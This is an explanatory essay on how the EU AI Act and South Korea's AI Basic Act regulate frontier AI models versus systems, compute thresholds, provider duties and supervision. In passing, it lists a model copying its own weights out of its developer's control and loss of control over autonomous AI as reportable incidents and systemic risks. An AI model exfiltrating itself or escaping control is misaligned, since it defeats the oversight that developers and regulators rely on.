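# Models and systems as the regulated object in EU and Korean frontier AI rules

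## What is the difference between an AI model and an AI system, and why must a law choose?

The European Union's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act regulate artificial intelligence across industries. Each sets safety duties for the most powerful AI, or frontier AI, and uses the amount of computation that went into training as a test of what counts as powerful. The EU duties concern *general-purpose AI models* and fall on the company that provides the model, while the Korean duties concern *AI systems* and fall on *AI business operators*. Models and systems are different things, often from different companies in different countries, so the choice of word can decide which company has to answer to the regulator.

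An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. It consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs become useful. An AI system is a working product or service built around one or more models, with an interface, tools, settings and safeguards. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses GPT models to produce its answers. The European Union's legislators made the same distinction in recital 97 of the AI Act (a recital is an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law). They wrote that models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own", and that they need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems.

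Taken alone, the EU and Korean definitions of an AI system could each describe a bare model running on a server. The European Union's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or content, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The Korean definition is similar. In the English translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) describes a system that infers predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect real and virtual environments, with varying autonomy and adaptability. For the EU, recital 97 removes most of the doubt about whether a model alone counts as a system.

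### One base model, two chat assistants

Suppose a US developer trains a large language model and offers it to other companies. A Korean firm builds a chat assistant on this base model for customers in Korea, and a German firm builds another on it for customers in Europe. Some customers are private individuals, and others are companies whose staff use the assistant at work.

The two firms can access the model in two ways. Through an application programming interface (API), their software sends text to the developer's servers and receives the model's reply, while the weights stay with the developer. If the developer publishes the weights, a firm can instead download a copy and run it on its own machines. Either way, the firm turns the model into a system by writing a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the customer's messages), connecting tools such as web search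 or an order database, and adding filters and logs. The access route greatly affects what each party can see and change.

| | US developer | Firm using the API | Firm using downloaded weights | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Holds and changes them | No access, though some developers offer fine-tuning (extra training) as a service | Holds a copy and can retrain it | No access |
| Training data | Chose it | Knows what the developer discloses | Knows what the developer discloses | Knows what the developer discloses |
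| System prompt | Can see it in API traffic if the contract allows | Writes it | Writes it | Usually cannot see it |
| Tools and connected data | May offer some | Chooses them | Chooses them | Uses them, sometimes switches them on or off |
| Monitoring of use | Can watch API traffic, but not downloaded copies | Can log its own assistant | Can log its own assistant | Sees its own conversations |

A developer that supplies a model through an API can spot misuse across all its clients, cut off an account or replace the model overnight. It can do none of this for copies that other firms have downloaded. Those firms can also retrain the model, and so can train away its safety behaviour. Fine-tuning through an API falls between these two cases, because the client supplies the examples while the developer's servers change the weights. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations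 for general-purpose AI models* (2025) leave the question of who has modified the model in such a case to case-by-case assessment, in which control over the weights may be an important factor.

Neither route gives the German firm access to the training data, and however much it tests its assistant, it will learn little about what the model was trained on. Documentation provides some of this information. The EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA (2024), lists two relevant annexes of the AI Act. Annex XI covers the model's technical documentation, and Annex XII covers what the model's provider must tell firms that integrate it.

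Safeguards also come from both the model and the system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this, and systems where such output is foreseeable and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The precautions in recital 12 include data cleaning and refusal training, which mostly take place while a developer is making the model. They also include prompt guardrails, output filters and abuse detection, which a firm can add to a finished product. This part of the ban applies to the provider of the system. If that is the German firm, and it works through the API, it can install the filters itself but depends on the US developer for the data cleaning.

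### What a computing threshold counts

Both laws need a way to pick out frontier AI, and both start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. The European Commission gives a formula for working it out from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak speed that the chips achieve. Multiplying FLOP per second by seconds gives a total in FLOP. In one of the Commission's worked examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours, or 720 million chip-seconds. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

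For many language models, training compute (C) can be estimated without knowing the hardware, using the formula C ≈ 6 · P · D, where P is the number of parameters (in practice, the weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training run. By this estimate, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

Regulators favor compute as a measure because it combines model size and the quantity of data in one number, and developers can estimate it before training ends. But the Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% error margin. For the most advanced models, developers should count the compute used for the main training run, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic training data, but they can leave out safety testing. The EU presumes that a general-purpose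 model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Korea's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, with further conditions.

Some commentary gets the unit wrong. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a law firm's guide, gives the Korean threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations *per second*, and the news outlet PYMNTS made the same mistake about a figure in the EU guidelines. Operations per second measure a machine's speed, which is H in the formula above. The Commission puts the peak speed of an H100, a common AI chip, at 989 trillion operations per second, so reaching 10^26 per second would take about 100 billion of them. A large company could, however, reach a total of 10^26 operations. Ten thousand H100s at half their peak speed would perform that many in about 234 days, and would pass the EU's 10^25 in a little over three weeks.

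Training compute is also a fact about the model's history, so writing a system prompt or building an interface does not increase it. If the US developer used 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train the model, then the Korean and German assistants both run on a model trained with that much compute, even if neither firm has trained anything. This causes no difficulty for a law about models, but Article 32 of the Korean Act, as given in English in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), applies to "an AI system" whose cumulative computation for learning reaches the threshold. On that wording alone, the Korean firm's assistant could be covered.

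### The two laws

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its parts applying in stages. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties of general-purpose model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain that providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the model duties. For AI systems, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office enforces the transparency rules and the bans on harmful practices where one company provides both the system and the underlying model, and where the system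 is inside a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities handle most other systems. The AI Office would therefore supervise the US developer's own chatbot, while a national authority would normally supervise the German firm's assistant.

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which some translators call the "Framework Act", on 26 December 2024, after an earlier bill had lapsed with the previous Assembly. The Act became law on 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026. The President signed the Enforcement Decree, which contains the computing threshold, only the day before the Act took effect (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, 2026). Park quotes the chair of the Assembly's Legislation and Judiciary Committee urging members to pass the bill first and amend any unfinished parts later. The regulator,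 the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), has since filled in much of the detail through the decree and guidelines.

Korea's administrative fines are small, at most KRW 30 million (about USD 20,000). MSIT is also holding back most investigations and fines for at least the first year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life, according to the US International Trade Administration's briefing for exporters, *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

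Both laws also regulate risky *uses* of AI, under separate rules that do not depend on training compute. The EU calls these uses high-risk and Korea calls them high-impact. The Korean list, in CSET's translation, includes energy supply, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, loan assessments and hiring, which is also on the EU's list. If the Korean firm adapted its assistant to score job applicants, these rules could apply even if the base model were tiny. They would not apply to an assistant that only recommends recipes, even if it used the largest model in the world. The Korean Act covers frontier safety in Article 32 and high-impact AI in Articles 33 to 35. The EU's high-risk rules do not apply yet. In July 2026 EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, partly because technical standards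 and national supervisory arrangements were late.

### Component, product or company

A legislature that wants the Korean and German assistants to be safe must decide whether to regulate the component, the product or the company. Each choice makes a different party responsible.

If the duty applies to the model, the US developer is responsible for meeting it. The developer chose the training data and can change the weights, and its single risk assessment covers both assistants and every other product built on the model. But the developer is abroad and cannot foresee everything its clients will connect the model to.

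Under a duty on the product, the Korean and German firms each answer for their own assistant, and the US developer answers only for products it offers itself. Regulators can reach local firms easily, and those firms control the prompt, the tools and the filters. CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, argued in its comments on the draft Korean decree that the company that controls the final application is "best positioned to assess and manage its risks", and that original developers should not face liability for changes they neither intended nor controlled.

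CCIA was writing about high-impact uses, where its argument is strong because a model developer may not know that a client's client is screening job applicants. The argument seems weaker for frontier risks. If a base model can help someone break into a power company's network, that ability came from training, and a small firm with API access can do little about it beyond filtering. CCIA's members include large model developers, which would benefit from the rule it proposed.

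The remaining option is to impose the duty on a company because of its size or role, regardless of what it sells. South Korea already does this for one duty, requiring foreign operators above certain turnover or user numbers to appoint a domestic representative. A company-based rule avoids arguments about where the model ends and the system begins, and it can cover what a developer does before any product exists. However, a test based on size could miss a small laboratory with a very capable model.

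Both laws use more than one anchor. The EU has duties for models and duties for systems, and under recital 97 the model duties continue when the model becomes part of a system, so the US developer and the German firm can both have duties for the same assistant. Article 32 of the Korean Act uses all three anchors. The threshold depends on the training of the component, the system is what must be kept safe, and the duty falls on an AI business operator, a category that includes both developers and the firms that build on their work.

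## What exactly does the EU regulate when it regulates a general-purpose model?

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, contained no rules for models. It sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, so software for screening job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. General-purpose models fit poorly into this scheme because they have no single intended purpose. The Council, which represents the national governments, addressed the problem in its December 2022 version by adding rules for "general purpose AI systems". The provider of such a system would have had to meet an adapted version of the high-risk requirements if customers could use the system for a high-risk purpose or build it into a high-risk system.

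OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council adopted its position in December 2022, and by the time the European Parliament adopted its own in June 2023, large language models dominated the debate. Parliament wanted to regulate the "foundation model", meaning a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, whether the provider offered it alone or inside a product. In the compromise of December 2023, the negotiators kept Parliament's focus on the model but used the Council's term "general-purpose", so the regulated object became the "general-purpose AI model". They also agreed on stricter rules for the most capable models. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) see the outcome as a shift from reactive to proactive regulation, but say it remains unclear how enforceable and durable the rules are.

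### Four definitions

The list on the European Commission's *Article 3* page includes four definitions that matter for models:

- A *general-purpose AI model* displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems. It makes no difference how the provider brings it to market. The definition leaves out models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before market release.
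- A *general-purpose AI system* is a system based on such a model that can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of another system.
- A *provider* develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, for money or free of charge. A company that puts a system into service under its own name is also a provider.
- A *downstream provider* is the provider of a system that integrates an AI model, either its own or another company's.

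In the running example, the US developer is the provider of the model. The German firm is the provider of its chat assistant and a downstream provider. If the US developer sells its own chatbot, it is also a downstream provider, because the definition covers companies that integrate their own models.

The Act still defines the general-purpose AI system, the category that the Council wanted to regulate in 2022, but sets no separate duties for it. Such a system is subject to the ordinary rules for AI systems, while the duties in Chapter V of the Act fall on the provider of the model inside it. The Act also has no separate category for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The European Commission explains that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model, and will typically be an AI system because it usually has some form of interface.

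### One model, many versions

Developers constantly revise their models by fine-tuning them, compressing them to run on cheaper chips and merging the weights of several versions. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats everything the original provider does to a model after the main training run starts as work on the same model, including changes after release. The provider must keep the model's documentation up to date, but updating the model does not legally create a new one.

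Training after release can push a model over the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk. If a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on a model before release and another 3 × 10^24 FLOP on improving it afterwards, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The Commission therefore expects providers to keep counting compute for as long as the model is in use. If a different company modifies the model, that company becomes a provider itself only if the change is significant. As a rough test, the Commission treats a change as significant if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

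### 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP

The Act gives no number for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. By contrast, the 10^25 FLOP figure for systemic risk is in Article 51 of the Act itself.

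The lower figure is based on recital 98, which describes models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general. The Commission considers 10^23 FLOP typical for a model of that size. This seems generous to developers, because by the formula C ≈ 6 · P · D, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP only after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Even the 3.8-billion-parameter model described earlier falls below the threshold. The Commission had originally proposed 10^22 FLOP (*EU AI Act unpacked #27*, by the law firm Freshfields). It raised the figure after concluding that the smaller models among its examples came from academic groups and research non-profits and did not represent the models the Act should cover.

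The test can also give the wrong answer, in which case the definition in Article 3 prevails. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech passes the test because it generates text, but it is not a general-purpose model because it does one narrow job. The Commission reaches the same result for models that only compose songs or only sharpen images. A model below 10^23 FLOP can still be general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range of tasks. Short summaries of the compute and output test tend to omit these exceptions, as does the Commission's own announcement, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

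Models with *systemic risk* form the upper tier. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from other models with equivalent impact. Its examples include making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and losing control of an autonomous model. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities.

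The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists the criteria, which include size, compute, benchmark results and the number of business users in the EU. This power matters for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent" model. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but not the compute used to train the parent. A distilled model could therefore retain much of its parent's ability while staying well under 10^25 FLOP.

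### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that its model will cross it. Since providers plan large training runs and reserve chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before training starts. A notification can therefore be due before training is complete. In it, the provider must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how it made the estimate.

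The provider can use the notification to argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. It has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, and the Commission strongly advises adding details of the model's architecture, size and training data. The obvious argument is that the model is no longer among the most advanced. According to the guidelines, the level of ability that counts as "high-impact capabilities" will rise as the leading models improve. But the compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission changes it by a separate legal act. As training runs grow, more models that trail the leaders will cross the threshold, and their providers can avoid the upper tier if their rebuttals succeed.

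A developer cannot rebut the classification of its model as posing systemic risk by pointing to safeguards. It may have trained the model to refuse questions about weapons and put filters around it, and may count these measures towards its duty to reduce risk. But the Commission bases the classification on what the model could do without them, whereas a regulator of finished products would normally give credit for safeguards.

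The provider's duties apply from when the model meets the legal test, and making the argument does not suspend them. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when the provider hears of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission has designated a model under the Annex XIII criteria, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

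### What the provider owes

Article 53 sets out the duties for general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds duties for those with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises both sets of duties and the exemption for open-source models. The table also includes two related duties from Articles 52 and 54.

| Duty of the model's provider | Ordinary model | Qualifying open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open-source or not |
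|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to firms that build systems on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an authorised representative, if based outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notify the Commission of the model | No | No | Yes |
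| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack | No | No | Yes |

Article 53 mostly requires providers of general-purpose models to supply information. They must document the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use, and show this documentation to the AI Office on request. Article 53 does not require them to make the model safe. Safety duties begin with Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep looking for dangerous behaviour and reducing the risks they find throughout the model's life.

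The Commission borrows its definition of a serious incident from the one legislators wrote for AI systems. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The model can lead to these events directly or indirectly, so a failure in the German firm's assistant could trigger a reporting duty for the US developer. The Commission also includes serious security breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control.

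Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts delivered to the Commission in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission focuses on checking whether signatories follow the code, and may treat their commitments as a reason to lower a fine. Companies that do not sign must demonstrate compliance another way, for example by comparing their own measures with the code, and can expect more requests for information.

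### The limits of the open-source exemption

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's parameters, including its weights, along with information about its architecture and how to use it. The developer must also release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research, or if it requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of monthly users. The Commission does accept proportionate restrictions on uses that would put public safety or fundamental rights at significant risk.

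The developer cannot charge for the model either, and the Commission reads this condition broadly. A model fails the condition if academics can use it free of charge but businesses must pay, or if it is available only on the developer's website and the site carries advertising. The developer may sell optional support or premium tools as long as the model itself remains free.

Even if a model meets every condition for the exemption, its provider must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary. The Commission reasons that open weights reveal how a model is built but do not necessarily reveal much about the data behind it. The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models. If the US developer published the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, it would have every duty in the right-hand column of the table unless it rebutted the presumption.

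### When a company sells only a system

A model provider's duties depend on placing the model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Providing access through an API, a download, a cloud service or a copy on a customer's own servers counts. But many companies never offer their model separately. If only separate sales counted, a developer could avoid Chapter V by selling just a finished chatbot.

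Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own general-purpose model into its own system and puts that system on the market has also placed the model on the market. It then has both sets of duties. For its chatbot, the US developer must document the model, publish the training summary and, above the threshold, manage systemic risk. As provider of the system, it must also tell people that they are talking to an AI and mark the output as artificially generated. The marking duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to those already on the market since 2 December 2026.

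Responsibility is easier to divide in the German firm's case. The US developer is responsible for the model, which it placed on the market when it first made it available in the EU, and the German firm is responsible for the assistant. If the developer had supplied the model only in Korea, and the Korean firm then began selling its assistant to customers in Europe, the model would count as placed on the EU market as soon as the assistant was. The US developer would normally be the model's provider, but if it had clearly excluded the EU market, the Korean firm would be the provider instead.

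It is less clear whether the model duties cover internal use. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company does not owe these duties if it uses its own model purely for internal processes, those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and the use does not affect people's rights. A bank that trained a general-purpose model and used it to score loan applications would fail the third condition, and probably the second.

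The exception does not extend to the most powerful models. According to Recital 97, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". But a recital guides the interpretation of a law and does not itself create duties. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". A developer that used a very capable model only internally, to help train the next one, could argue that it had not placed the model on the market and that the research exclusion in Article 3 covered the model. The Commission, however, treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the main training run and may require notification before training is complete. The recital supports the Commission's reading, but the wording of Article 2 gives the developer a serious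 argument.

### Who supervises what

The AI Office enforces the model duties, and national authorities supervise most systems, except where one company supplies both the model and the system. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that exception. According to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and made the first formal amendments to the AI Act.

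The original Article 75 gave the AI Office powers over a system when the same provider had developed both the system and its model. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of such systems. It also covers cases where the model and system providers belong to the same undertaking, so a corporate group cannot change its supervisor by putting the model in one subsidiary and the product in another. National authorities still supervise some systems even when one company makes both the model and the system. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI that manages critical infrastructure, and certain systems used by police, border authorities, banks and courts.

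| In the running example | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| The US developer's model, whichever product contains it | AI Office |
| The US developer's own chatbot | AI Office |
| A chatbot from a sister company, built on the same model | AI Office |
| A system from the US developer that controls a city's water supply | National authority |
| The German firm's assistant | National authority |
| Another company's use of any of these products at work | National authority |

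The last row follows from the rule that the AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. If a Munich insurer gives its staff the US developer's chatbot, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the insurer. The AI Office also supervises providers of systems inside a very large online platform or search engine, regardless of who made the model.

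The Digital Omnibus changed little for models themselves. None of its 47 recitals mentions a change to the thresholds or the duties in Articles 51 to 55. It did remove the Commission's power, still described in the 2025 guidelines, to give a code of practice general validity across the EU. Providers can still rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

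In some respects the AI Office has stronger powers over systems than over models. When it supervises a system, the Digital Omnibus lets its officials enter business premises in the EU, question staff, copy records and seal rooms. The office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company cooperates. The Commission's listed powers over models include no right to enter premises. A developer that sells its own chatbot is therefore open to inspections that a developer selling only API access may avoid, even if their models are equally powerful.

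Supervising models and systems separately creates a practical problem for the authority in charge of the German firm's assistant. If the assistant gives dangerous answers, the cause may lie in the model, and the German firm may know little about how the developer trained it. Article 75 partly solves this for high-risk systems. A national authority that cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model can ask the AI Office to obtain it. National authorities can also ask the AI Office to request a model's technical documentation when they need it for their own work. As a downstream provider, the German firm can itself file a complaint with the AI Office if it believes that the US developer has broken the model rules.

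## What does South Korea's computing threshold apply to?

South Korea's AI Basic Act has no equivalent of the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models (Chapter V). KLRI, the institute that publishes English translations of Korean statutes, lists 46 articles in the Korean Act's 20 January 2026 version, and none of their titles mentions a model (KLRI, 2026). The Korean Act deals with frontier AI in Article 32, which has only three paragraphs.

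In Park's translation, the first paragraph requires an AI business operator to ensure the safety of "an AI system" whose cumulative computation for learning reaches a level set by Presidential Decree. The operator must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the AI lifecycle and set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to AI-related safety accidents. The second paragraph requires the operator to submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT, and the third lets the minister specify how operators should meet these requirements.

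Article 2 defines an AI system by what it does, which is to infer results such as predictions, recommendations and decisions. In CSET's translation, "artificial intelligence" means the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning and understanding language. Neither definition mentions weights, training or a user interface. The Act also defines high-impact AI and generative AI as kinds of AI system. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, summarises eleven key definitions, none of which covers a general-purpose model.

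ITIF considers the definition of an AI system so broad that it could include statistical models in spreadsheets. It proposes limiting the term to machine-learning systems whose parameters are unknown to the provider or user. This breadth matters little for Article 32, because no spreadsheet comes near the computing threshold. The definition is still a problem because it covers both bare models and finished products, as ITIF's narrower wording would.

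### From California's models to Korea's systems

Park considers Article 32 to be in line with the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom in November 2023, and the Seoul Declaration, agreed at the next summit in May 2024. According to Park, the article was also partly inspired by SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Three months later, South Korea's National Assembly passed a binding safety duty based on training compute. California later enacted the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks before the Korean Act.

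South Korea's computing threshold applies to AI systems, whereas California's SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was directed at models. This is probably because the Korean Act already based its other categories on the term "AI system" and had no separate term for a model. Park notes that, unlike the later California law, the Korean decree applies to "AI systems in general, not just general-purpose models". A specialised system for designing proteins could therefore fall under Article 32 if it met the conditions, whereas the EU's model duties would not apply to a model that did only that.

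### The three conditions in the decree

Article 24 of the Enforcement Decree sets three conditions:

- The cumulative compute used for training is at least 10^26 FLOP.
- The system uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
- The system's level of risk could have broad and significant effects on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The September 2025 draft of the decree, as quoted in Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, contained the figure of 10^26 but left the remaining criteria to be set by ministerial notice in light of technological development and the degree of risk. The trade association CCIA asked MSIT to put all the criteria in the decree itself, where they would be legally binding, and the final decree does so.

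A system must meet all three conditions. 김 (2026), in the ZDNet Korea news article *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, states this explicitly about the decree in force, and ZwillGen's guide agrees. An earlier law firm summary of the drafts, Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* (2025), instead describes the rules as covering systems above 10^26 FLOP "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". Under the final decree, Article 32 does not apply to a dangerous system trained with less compute than this, or to an outdated one trained with more.

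In Korea, exceeding 10^26 FLOP establishes only one of the conditions for Article 32 to apply, so the threshold is much less decisive than the EU's, which creates a presumption of systemic risk. A developer that concludes its system is no longer state of the art has no presumption to rebut. The Act lets operators ask MSIT to confirm whether their AI is high-impact, but Article 32 contains no similar procedure for frontier AI. Operators can still take questions to a help desk that, according to the International Trade Administration, gives case-specific guidance on which duties apply.

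The threshold is high. A one-trillion-parameter model would reach it after training on about 17 trillion tokens, by the formula C ≈ 6 · P · D. Asia Business Daily, reporting on the draft decree, wrote that no Korean or foreign model yet met the standard, though the government expected some to do so. Park cites contrary estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in March 2026 put xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10^26. Both models were already available when MSIT published its draft. Park calls such figures speculative, and developers rarely publish their own. No Korean model had reached the threshold when Park was writing.

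### Criticism of the compute test

Park wants the government to reconsider the 10^26 figure because a model's abilities now depend heavily on the computing power it uses while answering, as well as on its training. A company can let the same model reason for two seconds or two hours. The training compute is the same either way, but the product that reasons for longer may be able to do much more.

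ITIF wants the National Assembly to drop the compute criterion. It argues that training compute measures the resources used to make a model but is a poor guide to the effects of using it, which modest fine-tuning can greatly increase. It proposes instead that South Korea's AI Safety Institute test AI after deployment in high-impact sectors, track failures and publish the findings. This would move supervision from the model towards the finished product. Supervision would also begin only once people were using the AI, which is late if the worry is that a new model could help someone build a weapon.

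CCIA also opposes compute thresholds. It cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that it considers comparable to models Korea would regulate but that used much less compute. The European Commission could designate such a model if it met the EU's criteria, whereas MSIT could not do so until the decree was changed. CCIA adds that a threshold that applies mainly to US companies could breach South Korea's trade commitments. CCIA represents some of those companies, but it is right that the Korean test can miss comparable models that used less compute.

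### What a covered operator must do

MSIT has filled in the details of Article 32 through a public notice on safety and the *AI Safety Assurance Guideline*. It issued the notice under the minister's power in Article 32(3). It assigned the guideline to the AI Safety Institute and published the final version on 22 January 2026 with the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research body. The guideline is not binding, and Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines* (2026) describes it as a reference instrument that may change as the law, the technology and the risks develop.

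The Act requires operators to ensure "safety" without defining it, which is a problem for both documents. 김 and 홍 (2026) argue in *인공지능기본법상 안전 개념에 대한 법적 연구*, a Korean legal study, that this omission makes the scope of the safety duties unclear. The draft notice partly addressed the problem by defining risk. According to *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025), a briefing by the Korean law firm BKL, risk meant the possibility that the use of an AI system could infringe fundamental rights or endanger public safety, so far as this was technically foreseeable. Public safety covers more people than the service's customers. MSIT interprets much of the rest of the Act as protecting "users", but Park reads the safety guideline as protecting the public.

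ZwillGen describes the programme that MSIT expects. The developer looks for systemic risks, errors, bias, security weaknesses and possible misuse, drawing on research, past incidents and red-team testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the AI fail. A multidisciplinary group then assesses each risk by factors such as severity, likelihood and manageability. This group must be independent of the development, business and marketing teams. The developer sets priorities and approves mitigation plans, with more senior managers approving the plans for greater risks. It then repeats the assessment to check that the measures worked.

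A safety incident is an event with a significant impact on life, safety, fundamental rights or public safety. ZwillGen's examples range from exposure of personal data to loss of control over the AI. The developer must have a dedicated response team, monitor continuously for early warning signs, train everyone involved in the AI's lifecycle, and meet several deadlines.

| Event | What the developer sends to MSIT | Deadline |
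|---|---|---|
| It determines that its AI meets the three conditions | Documentation of its safety measures | Three months |
| A modification increases the risk, or it discovers new risks | A further submission | One month |
| It becomes aware of a safety incident | A first report | 24 hours |
| The same incident | A report on the initial response | Seven days |
| The same incident | A report on how it resolved the incident | 15 days |

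The draft notice also required annual submissions, according to Baker Botts's summary. The Korean and EU timetables differ most at the start. The EU's two-week notification can be due before training ends, while a Korean submission describes measures the operator has already taken. MSIT may therefore learn of a new frontier model much later than the Commission does.

MSIT can fine an operator for breaking Article 32 only if the operator then disobeys a corrective order. ITIF lists only three grounds for administrative fines: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying a corrective order. If an operator neglected its risk assessment, MSIT would first have to investigate and order it to comply. MSIT can also issue suspension orders, which could cost the operator of a popular service far more.

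### How the guideline counts compute

Whether Article 32 applies depends partly on which compute an operator has to count. According to BKL, the draft guideline explained which systems the threshold covers, when to assess cumulative compute, what to include and how to calculate it. Baker Botts lists three methods: theoretical estimation, empirical or statistical estimation, and hardware logs. These methods seem close to those the EU permits.

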